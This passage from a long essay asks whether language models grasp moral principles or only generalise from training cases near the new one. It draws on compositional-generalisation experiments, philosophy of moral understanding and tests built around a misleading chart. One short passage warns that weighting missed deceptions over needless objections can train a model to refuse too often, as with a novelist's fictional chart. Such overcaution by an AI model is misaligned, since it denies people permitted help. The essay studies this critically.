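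Chang and colleagues also found that pairs of tokens leading to the same intermediate token lay close together in the trained network's representation space, and the clusters were tighter for inputs with a higher k. Inputs outside coverage formed no clusters. When the researchers replaced one pair's internal activity with that of a pair from another cluster, the network's output changed to match, so the clusters helped produce the answers. A defender of the coverage view can use this to explain where a good representation space comes from, since here it came from fragments that shared contexts in training and not from a built-in principle.

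### How much data coverage takes

Chang and colleagues proved how many training inputs a two-step task with n tokens needs. Suppose a learner generalizes exactly as far as the k-coverage of a random training set. If one ignores logarithmic factors, it will almost certainly handle every new combination of familiar entries once the number of training inputs N exceeds

N ≈ n^(2.5 − 0.5/k)

For k of 2 or more, they also proved that there are tasks on which a smaller training set will almost certainly leave gaps.

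A rough calculation shows where the exponent comes from. There are n² possible pairs and n intermediate tokens, so about n pairs lead to each token. If training includes a fraction p of the n³ possible inputs, two pairs that lead to the same token will share about np² contexts. When this number is small, the probability that they share at least k contexts is roughly (np²)^k, so each pair is linked to about n(np²)^k others. For no pair to be isolated, the number of links per pair must be above 1, so p must be at least n^(−(k+1)/(2k)). Multiplying this minimum by n³ gives the formula.

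The exponent is 2 when k is 1 and 2.25 when k is 2, and it approaches 2.5 as k grows. Doubling the number of tokens therefore requires between 4 and about 5.7 times as much data.

To check this, Chang and colleagues measured the smallest training set that let a model reach 99 percent accuracy on new combinations soon after it had mastered the training inputs. They repeated this for vocabularies of 50 to 200 tokens. The measured exponent was 2.13 for a model with 68 million parameters, 2.26 for 96 million and 2.28 for 1.5 billion, all within the predicted range. The exponent for Mamba, a different kind of network, was also within that range. A task with three steps gave exponents between 2.50 and 2.61.

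Chang and colleagues conclude that the growth of the data requirement depends mainly on the data, not on the size of the model. The evidence fits this conclusion slightly less well for a task that computes two intermediate tokens separately and then combines them, where the exponent fell from 2.47 in the smallest model to 2.17 in the largest. The exponent describes only how fast the requirement grows, so a larger model might still need less data at any given vocabulary size. For questions in ordinary language, Chang and colleagues cite *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025), which found that the data needed rose steeply with the number of steps.

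### When one fact matters twice

In another task, the second token helped determine the intermediate token and also affected the output directly. Chang and colleagues call this path ambiguity. Two pairs that lead to the same intermediate token are then no longer interchangeable unless they also have the same second token, so each pair provides much less evidence about the others.

On the ordinary two-step task, accuracy on new combinations jumped to nearly perfect at about 20,000 training inputs. With path ambiguity, the model still failed after training on 50,000 of the roughly 61,000 available inputs. Neither a model with 1.5 billion parameters nor Mamba did noticeably better. One model reached 96 percent accuracy after 36,000 passes, but it had formed a separate cluster for each combination of intermediate token and second token, rather than a single representation of the intermediate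 token that it could use everywhere.

Moral situations probably often have this structure. Whether the audience for a chart is a child affects both what the audience will believe and how much care the presenter owes them. Even if an adult and a child would form the same false belief, a learner could not safely substitute one for the other, so a learner that relied on substitution would need separate evidence for each kind of audience.

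Chang and colleagues then trained models to use chain of thought, writing out the intermediate token before the output. The exponent for the three-step task fell from about 2.6 to 1.76, and the data needed for tasks with two, three and five steps now grew at nearly the same rate. Chang and colleagues think writing out the steps turns a long task into a series of single lookups.

Chain of thought only partly fixed path ambiguity. It improved accuracy, but not to 100%, under training conditions that were sufficient for the ordinary task, and the model's representation of the intermediate token still varied with the second token. The models were also given the correct intermediate token for every training input. For the misleading chart, someone would have to supply the corresponding step, such as "a reader will think that one firm does far better".

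### Two ways past the boundary

Chang and colleagues describe two mechanisms besides substitution by which networks can generalize, in what they call a preliminary classification. They would attribute a success outside coverage to one of these or to something similar.

Property-based generalization uses a fact about an operation that holds for all inputs. If a learner knows that the order of two tokens never matters, it can answer "b a" after seeing only "a b", even if no shared context connects them. Another such fact is that some part of the input never affects the output, as is true of surface features. A learner that understood that the type of document never matters in itself could generalize directly from diplomas to charts.

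Chang and colleagues use the same idea to interpret the "reversal curse". A language model that has learned B is a parent of A often fails to conclude that A is a child of B. Substitution cannot produce this conclusion, because statements in one direction provide no evidence about fragments in the other. A network designed to learn inverse relations could produce it.

Shared-operator generalization uses the same operation in more than one place. If both steps of a task used the same lookup table, a learner could use an entry in the second step even if it had seen that entry only in the first. Likewise, a model that had learned from forged letters how to estimate what a reader will believe could do the same for a chart.

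These mechanisms give the distinct-competence view considerable support, because they let a model succeed on cases that no chain of observed substitutions reaches. One of them works by reusing a part. If a model used them to recognise a principle in a case outside its coverage, the strict coverage view would be false, even if the model had learned the property or the operation from cases. However, Chang and colleagues used random tables in their main experiments to exclude both mechanisms, so those experiments don't show how often networks acquire them.

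*Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) tested something close to the shared-operator case, using two-step questions whose intermediate entity had not appeared in any two-step training example. A standard transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, and an ordinary "looped" transformer, which runs the same layers more than once, both answered almost none of them. Zhang and Chen then designed looped networks that pass the intermediate entity to the second run as an ordinary input token. Two of the three versions answered almost perfectly when trained to predict only the answer. When they trained these networks to predict every token, as developers train language models, accuracy rose and then declined, although the networks could still recall both facts. So a network can learn to reuse an operation beyond its two-step examples, but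 this depended on its design and on what it was trained to predict.

### From lookup tables to principles

The exact definition does not transfer directly to principles stated in language. Chang and colleagues leave inputs of varying length and more natural data to later work. A request for a chart does not divide neatly into fragments, and nobody could list all the contexts in a language model's training text. The definition also requires two fragments to agree in every context they share, so a single mislabelled case would stop the chart and the diploma from counting as equivalent. Moral cases written by different people are also less consistent than the entries in a lookup table.

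Language also contains the regularities that random tables leave out. A model trained on a wide range of text has seen the words "mislead", "chart" and "reader" related in many ways, and it can use the same knowledge at different steps. Failure outside coverage on random tables therefore does not prove that a language model must fail on an unfamiliar case of deception. The k-coverage of its moral training cases is better understood as an estimate of what substitution alone would achieve.

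Still, regularities in language do not guarantee that a model will combine the facts it has learned. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which language models could recall each of two facts but failed on questions that required both. The failures varied by subject, and sometimes a model retrieved the correct intermediate entity but its later layers did not use it. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), researchers trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of general text. They then gave the models three people's birth years, three statements that one person was born in the same year as another, and a question that required combining one of those statements with one of the birth years. Guessing would succeed a third of the time. Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers did better, at about 50 percent, and most of this advantage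 disappeared when the researchers added 500 tokens of background text. Larger models may well do better, especially if they write out their steps.

Some evidence also suggests that a version of coverage matters for practical tasks. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained models on sequences of operations, such as sorting a string of letters and then keeping only the vowels. They tested the models on new sequences, some of which had the same overall effect as a sequence from training. Models that had learned only from final outputs had nearly zero accuracy when no test sequence had an equivalent in training, and about 80 percent accuracy when all of them did. Models that also learned from the intermediate results did much better on new sequences of the same length, though they too got worse when operations appeared in positions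 that were rare in training.

Pruthi and colleagues found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters, to predict the output of real computer programs. Accuracy improved substantially when the fine-tuning data included other programs that did the same job, and only slightly when it did not. Pruthi and colleagues do not claim that this overlap was the only cause, since they could not control how the real programs differed.

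Pruthi and colleagues' results also depend on how strictly they define a new case. When they treated two sequences as the same if they agreed on 1 percent of inputs, models scored 4 percent on the remaining new sequences. When they required agreement on 95 percent of inputs, many near-equivalents counted as new, and models scored 84 percent. Someone who tests a model on unfamiliar moral situations must likewise decide, for example, whether a misleading chart about hospital waiting times is new to a model trained on charts about customer satisfaction.

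The most useful lesson for the company is that substitution requires writing cases in which a diploma and a chart appear in the same circumstances, including some where both are acceptable, so that the data show where the two are alike.

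## What it is to understand why a principle applies

If the company wrote those cases, its model might give the right verdict on every diploma and chart it was shown. That would not settle whether it understood why the verdicts were right, because philosophers disagree about what such understanding is. Some think it is a set of abilities, some think it is a kind of moral knowledge, and others think it depends on how a mind or network is organised internally. These accounts lead to different conclusions about a student, an editor and an imaginary machine.

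### A student, an editor and a machine

The student has taken a course in ethics. When her teacher asks why it is wrong to create a false impression, she replies that other people act on what they come to believe. She then approves the chart whose axis starts at 95, because all its figures are accurate, and objects to the chart of a patient's temperature, because its axis does not start at zero. (Language models, too, sometimes define a concept correctly and then misapply it.)

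An editor has checked a newspaper's graphics for thirty years. He stops misleading charts and passes honest ones, even when the design is new to him. If colleagues ask what is wrong with a chart, he can only say that it looks wrong.

The machine comes from Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), which argues against the idea that a system is intelligent if it can reply sensibly in conversation, whatever the other person types. Block imagined that programmers had listed every sensible typed conversation that fits into an hour. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one and types its next line. After each new sentence, it searches again for conversations that begin with everything typed so far. It can discuss diplomas and charts as well as its programmers could, although it only looks up its replies.

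Nobody could build Block's machine, which looks up whole conversations. If only 1,000 sensible sentences could come next at each point, there would be 10^90 conversations of 30 sentences, and the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. But Block only needs the machine to be conceivable. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it, a doctrine he calls psychologism. The doctrine does not require intelligent beings to think as humans do. Block imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and enjoy our films, and whose psychology turns out to work quite differently from ours. He thinks it would be chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. He therefore accepts that many kinds of processing can produce intelligent behaviour, but he excludes looking up whole conversations.

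### Understanding as ability

Alison Hills defends the ability account in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). She separates understanding why something is wrong from merely knowing why. Suppose a teacher tells the student that it is wrong to send an employer a forged diploma because the employer will rely on a qualification the applicant does not have. If the student has good grounds to trust the teacher, she now knows the verdict and the reason. To understand why the forgery is wrong, according to Hills, she must also be able to:

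- follow someone else's explanation of why it is wrong
- explain why in her own words
- conclude that it is wrong from the information that the employer will rely on it
- draw the right conclusion when the reason is similar but not the same
- give the right reason when told that it is wrong
- give the right reason for the verdict in a similar case

Being able to adjust when the reason changes matters most in new situations. If the student hears that the diploma is a prop in a play and that everyone in the audience knows this, she should conclude that nobody is wronged. Someone who had only memorised "forged diplomas are wrong" would not reach that conclusion.

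On this account, the student in the example does not understand the principle, because she draws the wrong conclusion from the facts about each chart. The editor draws the right conclusions but cannot explain them or name the reasons behind them, so he has at most part of what Hills requires. Block's machine is harder to exclude, because every ability on Hills's list can be tested by typing words and reading the reply, and the machine would pass. Hills could answer that the machine does not grasp the reasons, but then grasping would have to be more than having the abilities, and she would need to add a condition about what happens inside the machine.

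The account is also compatible with the coverage view. Hills requires correct conclusions from similar reasons, so whether a model qualifies depends largely on how similar the reasons have to be. A model trained on diplomas, props and practical jokes might handle the diploma in the play by substitution alone. It could have all six abilities for cases near its training data and lack them for more distant ones. It would then meet Hills's criteria for understanding why forged diplomas are wrong, but not for understanding why the misleading chart is wrong.

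*Becoming One's Own Moral Compass* raises a different objection. Hills values moral understanding partly because a person who has it need not rely on others to tell her what to do. The paper argues that accounts like hers, which equate understanding with grasping reasons, cannot explain why understanding would bring this independence. The list shows this difficulty, since each ability on it begins with an explanation, a reason or a verdict that another person could supply. The user who wants the chart supplies none of these. A model could answer every question about deception correctly and still draw the chart, because nobody had asked it whether the chart was deceptive.

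### Understanding as knowledge

Paulina Sliwa (2017), in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, rejects the separation between understanding and knowledge. She argues that moral understanding is the ability to know right from wrong, and that Hills's account is too narrow, partly because it cannot explain why first-hand experience matters so much for moral understanding. A tenant whose landlord has deceived her with carefully chosen photographs may become much better at noticing such tricks but no better at explaining what is wrong with them. Sliwa can count this as a gain in understanding.

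Sliwa can therefore also count the editor as understanding which charts are wrong, even though he cannot say why. The student knows the general principle and the reason for it, but still lacks the ability to know right charts from wrong ones. This makes Sliwa's account the closest philosophical account to the coverage view, since neither requires a separate faculty for handling reasons beyond whatever enables someone to get cases right. But Sliwa's account concerns an ability to gain knowledge, not a store of verdicts, and it is neutral about how that ability works. A defender of the coverage view must add that it works by relating new cases to old ones, and an opponent could equally add that it works by recombining parts.

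Sliwa reduces understanding to knowledge, so whether her account excludes Block's machine depends on what knowledge requires. Most philosophers hold that knowing something requires at least believing it, and a list of conversations does not seem to believe anything. But some hold that a true belief is knowledge if a reliable process produced it, and the machine's search is perfectly reliable.

Hills and Sliwa's disagreement also affects what to expect from telling a model the reasons for its rules. An explanation in the training data is a kind of testimony. For Hills, testimony can easily pass on knowledge of why the diploma is wrong, but not the abilities that make up understanding. Sliwa can grant that a single explanation does little, since someone can know about one case without being able to know right from wrong in others. On either view, a model's ability to repeat an explanation doesn't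 show that the model understands it.

### Understanding as internal organisation

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, look for understanding inside the network. They start from a common idea in philosophy, that to understand something is to grasp how its parts are connected. They use research in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, to work out which connections a language model has formed. They distinguish three levels of understanding.

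Conceptual understanding connects different appearances of one thing. Researchers found a direction in the representation space of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, that became active in response to pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge and descriptions of it in several languages. It was most active only when the bridge itself was present. When the researchers raised this activity to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. The direction therefore helped cause the model's answers. The equivalent for our principle would be a direction that responded to deception in both diplomas and charts.

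State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts into facts and can track those facts as they change. The main example is Othello-GPT, a small network that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves, without the rules or a picture of the board. Researchers could read the state of all 64 squares from its internal activity. When they altered that activity to represent a different position, the network output moves that were legal in the altered position but not in the real one. A model with this kind of understanding of the chart would represent what the chart's reader believes, and would update that representation as the user changed the axis or added a note.

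Principled understanding connects many facts through the rule behind them. Beckmann and Queloz hold that a network has it when a compact circuit, a part of the network that carries out one reusable computation, takes over from memorised cases. In their central example, a one-layer network learned to add numbers modulo 113, which means adding them and keeping the remainder after division by 113. For instance, 55 + 71 is 126, which leaves 13. The full table has 12,769 entries. The network could have memorised the ones it saw, and early in training it did, but it ended up treating each number as an angle on a circle of 113 steps. It added the two angles using standard formulas from trigonometry and gave every possible answer c a score:

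score(c) = sum over several k of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

Here k is the number of times one goes around the circle in counting from 0 to 113. For k = 1, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.998, which is too close to separate them well. Larger values of k separate neighbours better, but they also give high scores to some wrong answers farther away. The network added the scores for five values of k, and only the right answer scored high on all five. The same circuit works for every pair of numbers, including pairs that were not in training.

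This account applies most clearly to Block's machine, which has only memorised cases and so understands nothing, however well it talks. The student has learned a sentence that is not connected to anything she could work out about a reader. The editor's inability to explain himself does not count against him, since the network cannot explain trigonometry either. He has principled understanding if some compact process in his head estimates what readers will believe, but not if he relies on thousands of remembered charts. His colleagues could not tell which he was doing by watching him work.

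Beckmann and Queloz describe large models as a "motley mix" of mechanisms that run in parallel. They do not present a circuit for a moral principle, but their other evidence suggests that a language model would not rely on one alone. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 used one process that placed the sum near 92 and others that determined its final digits, which together gave 95. Other researchers found a circuit that correctly tracked the logical form of an argument, but mechanisms that responded to the argument's content often overwhelmed it, so models were less likely to accept valid arguments with implausible premises. A model that objects to the chart might therefore be using both remembered warnings about cut axes and some computation of what a reader will believe.

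Researchers can partly separate the components. Beckmann and Queloz report an experiment in which researchers removed the parts of a model that mattered for only a few inputs. The model became much worse at reciting text and at answering factual questions from memory, but its logical reasoning largely survived. This supports the idea that stored cases and shared procedures are distinct inside a network, but it doesn't show whether any particular moral judgment comes from one or the other. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that even broad success in behaviour cannot show whether a model relies on unifying principles or on many shallow shortcuts.

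Compactness may also be too strict a requirement in ethics. Moral principles have exceptions, unlike modular addition. A principle can have a compact circuit only if the cases it applies to have enough in common.

### Whether moral cases form a pattern

John McDowell argued in *Virtue and Reason* (1979) that what virtue requires cannot be reduced to a code. However carefully the code is written, applying it mechanically will seem wrong in some cases. The company would soon run into such cases. A rule against false statements permits the misleading chart, a rule against cut axes forbids the temperature chart, and an exception for medical charts would permit a drug company to exaggerate its results. McDowell held that a virtuous person knows what to do by being "one who sees situations in a certain distinctive way", as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism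 and Moral Generalism* (2016). This description fits the editor well, but he could still be following a rule. As the encyclopedia reports, critics of the comparison with perception point out that people can also just see that a sentence is ungrammatical, although grammar has rules.

Particularists, who deny that morality depends on principles, usually add that reasons behave differently in different contexts. The fact that an audience will come to believe something false counts against a chart but may be the whole point of a magic trick. Generalists, who think that morality depends on principles, reply that such variation can be regular. Perhaps only a limited number of considerations can count as reasons, and only a limited number of further facts can cancel or reverse them.

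Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, argue that right actions must share some pattern that can be described without moral terms, because people learn words such as "right" and "wrong" from a finite number of examples. They observe that descriptive information guides moral judgment at every step. We judge an action wrong when we hear that it broke a promise, right when we learn that breaking the promise saved a life, and wrong again when we learn that many more people died as a result. Other competent people can follow each change of verdict. If right actions had no such pattern in common, they argue, a learner could not use the examples to judge a new case. Since people do judge new cases, and often agree about them, Jackson, Pettit and Smith conclude that there must be a pattern that people have picked up.

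The random lookup tables of Chang and colleagues had no pattern, so a learner was in this position whenever it met an unseen entry. Learning requires a pattern, but nobody has to be able to state it. A network's parameters might capture it in a form too complicated for words, though it must still be shorter than a complete list. Both sides of the debate accept that two actions cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral way, which guarantees that a function from descriptions to verdicts exists. They agree that this function would not count as a principle, because it might be an enormous list, much like the one in Block's machine, full of irrelevant detail that explained nothing.

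Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, answered a version of this charge in *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999). He accepts for the sake of argument that we acquire moral concepts from instances, but denies that the instances must be similar in a way that only a generalist can allow. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, he compares what a learner acquires to knowing the word "and". Someone who knows the word can use it in "two and two make four", "John and Mary lifted the boulder" and "the smoke rose higher and higher". Dancy argues that these uses need not share a core meaning, and that a competent speaker understands the unusual ones without comparing them with a standard one. Similarly, he thinks an experienced moral judge knows a range of differences that cruelty can make to an action, which lets her see a new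 difference in a situation rather unlike those she has met.

The analogy shows that a competence can be real and learnable without resting on one common feature, but it does less to explain how people reach new uses. English speakers have heard "higher and higher" and "faster and faster" many times, so the example could equally illustrate coverage. Nate Jackson similarly complains in *John Dewey and the Possibility of Particularist Moral Education* that Dancy describes moral competence without adequately explaining how anyone learns it. Dancy's position remains open, however. In *Shapelessness and predication*, Tsu defends the thesis that moral terms pick out no pattern that can be stated in non-moral terms, and finds no compelling argument against it in the work of Frank Jackson, Pettit and Smith.

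The result matters to both views of what a model learns. If misleading charts, forged diplomas and cropped photographs had no pattern in common, no representation space calculated from descriptions could reliably place the next deception among them, and no compact circuit could pick it out. A weaker pattern would be enough for limited success. Some philosophers consider moral wisdom a skill that covers a wide range of situations but can fail in entirely new ones. A defender of the coverage view would expect this of both people and networks.

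### Kripke's problem

Even if there is a pattern, finitely many cases do not determine which one it is. Saul Kripke gives the classic argument in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He imagines someone who has never added numbers as large as 57, and defines an operation called "quus":

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Kripke imagines a person who answers 125 when asked for 68 + 57. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant quus, an operation that matches plus on every sum she has done before but gives 5 for this one. Kripke asks what fact about her shows that the sceptic is wrong. More examples would rule out only some of the infinitely many operations like quus.

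The same is true of the company's principle. Its lies and forgeries fit both "do not create a false impression" and "do not create a false impression, except by means of a chart". Tenenbaum's learner could at least work out which description the evidence favours. Kripke asks the deeper question of what would make it true that a learner had adopted one description and not the other.

Kripke argues that a person's disposition to answer 125 does not settle what she ought to answer, because people are also disposed to make mistakes. Someone who regularly forgets to carry a digit still means addition and gets it wrong. The problem is more acute for a language model. Its parameters and the way it picks its words fix how it will respond to the chart, but not whether drawing the chart would be a mistake about the company's principle or a correct application of the version with an exception. Looking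 for a circuit helps only up to a point. Researchers could check the one for modular addition against all 12,769 pairs, but nobody can list every situation in which someone might be deceived. Kripke adds that a machine can malfunction, and that what counts as a malfunction depends on what its designer intended.

For the coverage view, the difficulty is in choosing the measure of similarity. Infinitely many measures agree on the training cases but disagree about the chart, and the training cases do not determine which measure is right. The distinct-competence view faces the same difficulty with the parts of a principle. A model might combine "the reader will believe something" with "that belief is false", but it learned both parts from finitely many examples, and each could have a hidden exception. Adding a rule for how to apply a part does not help, because that rule would also need interpreting.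 Kripke considers the suggestion that "plus" can be explained through counting, and replies that "count" could also have a deviant meaning.

Kripke's solution appeals to a community. We say that someone means addition when her answers agree with ours often enough, and we correct her when they don't. Philosophers still dispute whether this is adequate, but it resembles what developers do when they compare a model's answers with those of people they trust. Learners also have built-in preferences for some continuations over others. People and networks will agree about the chart only if their preferences are similar enough, and neither view guarantees that they are.

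### Where behaviour would differ

On Hills's account, understanding and coverage lead to different behaviour, provided that one fixes in advance how far the reasons may change. A model that still draws the right conclusion when the new reason lies outside the k-coverage of its training cases has an ability that substitution could not give it. If the permitted changes stay within coverage, the two are indistinguishable. Sliwa's account does not separate them even in principle, since someone with wide enough coverage could know right from wrong in every case that came up.

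For Beckmann and Queloz, the difference lies in the mechanism. A complete lookup table and a circuit for modular addition would give identical answers, and only someone who looked inside could tell them apart. Researchers can look inside networks, as they did when they altered Othello-GPT's representation of the board, so they can find evidence of the difference even when behaviour is the same.

No real learner has a complete lookup table. Block's machine behaves as if it understood because its programmers prepared for every possible conversation in advance, which would take more storage than the universe could hold. A network that had memorised only some of the sums modulo 113 would fail on the rest, whereas the circuit gets them right. When memory and training data are limited, the difference in mechanism therefore leads to a difference in behaviour, but only in cases the stored ones do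 not cover.

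## What each view predicts for novel situations

If the two views predict different behaviour, they do so in novel situations. A situation can be new in several ways, and the views disagree about only some of them.

### Seven kinds of novelty

Suppose the company has trained its model on lies and forgeries, and the model now objects to them reliably. Testers could give it situations that are new in any of these ways:

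- Reworded: a landlord asks in slang for an invented letter from a former tenant.
- Same structure, new setting: a breeder wants a false pedigree for a horse he is selling, and no training case involved animals.
- New combination of familiar parts: the user asks for the satisfaction chart whose axis starts at 95. The model has learned how readers judge bars and why false beliefs do harm, but nothing in its training combined the two.
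- Surface cues against the principle: the company has added charts with cut axes to the training data, all of them misleading. A nurse then asks for a temperature chart that starts at 35 degrees.
- Wording fits, reason absent: a novelist wants the satisfaction chart as a false clue in a detective story. It will give readers a false impression, but both firms are fictional and nobody will act on it.
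- Relevant feature never in training: a chart distinguishes two firms only by red and green, and the training data never mentioned colour blindness.
- Principles in conflict: a hospital wants a chart of infections by ward. One ward has a single patient, so an accurate bar will reveal that she is infected, while a chart without it will make the hospital look safer than it is.

The table gives each view's prediction, followed by what its defender could say if the prediction failed.

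| Kind of novelty | Coverage view | Distinct-competence view |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded | Success. If not: the representation space still encodes wording. | Success. If not: the model misread the request. |
| Same structure, new setting | More errors as settings become less similar. If not: the space ignores setting, so the cases were close after all. | Success wherever the model understands the setting. If not: it lacked facts about the setting. |
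| New combination of familiar parts | Failure, unless training linked the parts. If not: some training text did link them. | Success if the model has every part. If not: a part was missing. |
| Surface cues against the principle | The verdict of the look-alike cases. If not: the space gives those cues little weight. | The correct verdict. If not: a learned habit overrode the competence. |
| Wording fits, reason absent | The model still objects, unless it was near similar exemptions. If not: training contained such exemptions. | The model helps. If not: it learned the wording without the reason. |
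| Relevant feature never in training | Failure, even if the user mentions the feature. If not: the added fact moved the case closer to familiar ones. | Failure, but success once the user mentions the feature. If not: the model did not understand the fact. |
| Principles in conflict | The model follows the principle with more or closer cases. If not: it had seen similar compromises. | The model looks for an answer that serves both reasons, such as a note that small wards are left out. If not: knowing two reasons does not settle their weight. |

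Rewording a familiar situation does not distinguish the two views, because both predict that the model will succeed. A situation with a feature that never occurred in training distinguishes them only if the testers also try telling the model about that feature. Situations in which two principles conflict are a poor test, because neither view predicts much about how the model will rank them.

Researchers can easily check some of the replies by searching the training data for text that links bar heights to false beliefs, and by testing separately whether the model can predict how readers judge bars.

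### Distance and missing parts

On the coverage view, accuracy should fall gradually as cases get further from the training data. On the distinct-competence view, it should depend on whether the model has the necessary parts. Suppose a model gets the three parts needed for the chart (the reader's belief, its comparison with the figures, and the presenter's role in any difference) right with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃. If the errors are independent, its accuracy on whole cases should be

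p = p₁ × p₂ × p₃

A model that gets each of a case's three parts right 95 percent of the time should get about 86 percent of whole cases right, however unfamiliar the combination. If it gets one of those parts, estimating readers' beliefs, right only 10 percent of the time, its accuracy on whole cases should drop to about 9 percent.

The two patterns can look alike in practice because a model may be worse at estimating beliefs in unfamiliar settings, which would make p₁ fall with distance. Testers therefore need to measure performance on the parts and on the whole task using the same cases. Results support the coverage view if a model gets every part right but still fails the whole task more often on distant cases. They support the distinct-competence view if performance on the parts predicts accuracy on the whole task and distance doesn't improve the prediction.

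### Adding honest charts

*Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2022) describes a test that does not require a general measure of distance. The test varies which combinations of two features appear in training, where one feature determines the right answer and the other is a distractor. The paper illustrates this with coloured shapes, but the first feature could equally be whether a document misleads, and the second whether it is a letter or a chart. The test case would then be a misleading chart.

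| Condition | Training cases | Learner that compares all features | Learner that applies the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | Misleading letters, honest charts | Either answer | Either answer |
| Zero shot | Misleading letters, honest letters | Objects | Objects |
| Partial exposure | Misleading letters, honest letters, honest charts | Undecided | Objects |

In the cue-conflict condition, "misleading" and "letter" predict the verdict equally well, so the answer shows only which feature the learner picks up more easily. The zero-shot condition doesn't separate the learners either, because charts are new and the test chart's only similarity to the earlier cases is that it misleads. In the partial-exposure condition, the test case is misleading like the bad letters, but it is a chart like the honest charts. A learner that compares all features therefore finds support for both verdicts.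 A learner that looks for a rule can infer that the type of document doesn't matter, because honest letters and honest charts get the same verdict.

Dasgupta and colleagues measure reliance on similarity by subtracting accuracy under partial exposure from accuracy in the zero-shot condition. They tested the measure on two learners whose workings they knew. They found no difference for a linear classifier, which can only apply a simple rule, and a large difference for a Gaussian process, which predicts from similarity to its training points.

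The coverage view predicts, surprisingly, that adding correctly labelled honest charts to the training data could make the company's model worse at spotting the misleading chart. A defender of the view can avoid this prediction by proposing a space in which the type of document hardly matters, but must do so before the test.

### Repairing an error

The views also disagree about what happens when the company corrects a mistake. If the model approves the chart and the staff add a hundred misleading charts to its training data, both views predict that it will improve mainly on charts. But suppose the staff instead explain that accurate information can mislead when people will infer more from it than it supports. If the model had not understood this, the distinct-competence view predicts that it will also improve on cropped photographs, selective quotations and carefully worded references.

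Wide improvement would not be conclusive, because an explanation might move the representations of all these cases closer together. The staff could compare the explanation with an equal amount of text that describes varied cases without explaining them. They would also have to leave photographs and quotations out of the explanation, or these would no longer be new cases.

### When the reason is absent

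The novelist's chart tests whether a model has learned the reason for the principle as well as its wording. A model could pass the partial-exposure test by applying "never create a false impression" regardless of how similar a case is to its training examples, and still refuse to help the novelist. Dasgupta and colleagues warn that learners that apply one rule everywhere may over-generalize in this way. Someone who understands the principle should stop applying it when nobody will act on the false belief.

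A model can easily pass a single case by accident, since it may have learned that everything is acceptable in fiction. Testers can avoid this by varying the setting and the reason for objecting separately. The model should object to the chart in a sales brochure and help with it in the detective story. It should also object if the detective story has a factual appendix that uses the chart to compare two real firms, and help if the brochure is a dummy that a printer will use to test inks and then shred. A model that judges only by the setting will get the first two cases right and the last two wrong.

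Testers should look at the whole pattern of responses, not just count refusals. A developer who treats missed deceptions as worse than needless objections may train a model to object too often, even if the model can tell the cases apart.

### What survives the mimicry argument

By the mimicry argument, none of these tests can distinguish the views if testers check only whether the verdicts are right. A distance defined from the correct verdicts groups the detective story with the honest charts and the appendix with the forged diploma, so a defender of coverage could count all four correct answers as judgments of similarity. The same applies to new combinations and misleading surface cues. A gradual fall in accuracy is no better evidence if someone chose the distances after seeing the results.

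Tests that change the training data are still informative. If a model used a distance defined from the correct verdicts, adding honest charts or removing a few forgeries would not change its accuracy. If its accuracy does change, it is not using that distance. If its accuracy stays the same, a defender of the coverage view can still explain the result by similarity, but that measure of similarity is functioning as a rule. Comparisons of parts and wholes are also still informative, provided that testers specify the parts in advance.

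### How physicists and students sort problems

Psychologists have studied how people recognise a principle beneath unfamiliar details, mostly using problems in physics and medicine. In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) gave 24 textbook problems to eight advanced physics doctoral students and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics. They asked both groups to sort the problems by how they would solve them, without working out the answers.

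The experts and novices made almost the same number of piles, 8.4 and 8.6 on average, but sorted the problems differently. All eight novices put together two problems about rotating disks, and seven put together two about blocks on inclined planes. The experts sorted by laws of physics. Six of the eight, for example, put together two problems that looked quite different but could both be solved by conservation of energy. The experts also took longer, about 45 seconds per problem compared with 30 for the novices.

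Chi and colleagues then wrote 20 problems that varied the objects involved and the laws needed largely independently. Two of the problems were identical except for the question at the end. The researchers describe how one person at each of several levels of expertise sorted the problems. The novice sorted entirely by surface features, and labelled two problems "Conservation of Energy" because their stories mentioned energy, although they required conservation of momentum. A physics professor's piles matched the researchers' analysis for all but one problem. A fourth-year physics student sorted by law, but made separate piles for problems that needed the same law and involved different objects.

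The coverage view predicts piles like the fourth-year student's, with understanding that spreads outwards from familiar kinds of problem. Other results fit the distinct-competence view better. Two physicists and two novices read the 20 problems and said which features had suggested their approach. The novices named things in the text, such as friction or a spring. The physicists named features they had to derive, such as a "before and after situation" or the absence of external forces. In a separate task, eight novices and eight graduate students circled the words that helped them judge a problem's difficulty, and the novices circled almost every word that the graduate students did. The experts apparently used much the same information and worked out more from it.

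One physicist's comments on a single problem show both processes. When she read that a block was dropped from a height, the familiar phrase immediately made her think of conservation of energy. She settled on that law only after reading on and confirming that it applied, because the problem had a clear beginning and end and no energy was lost.

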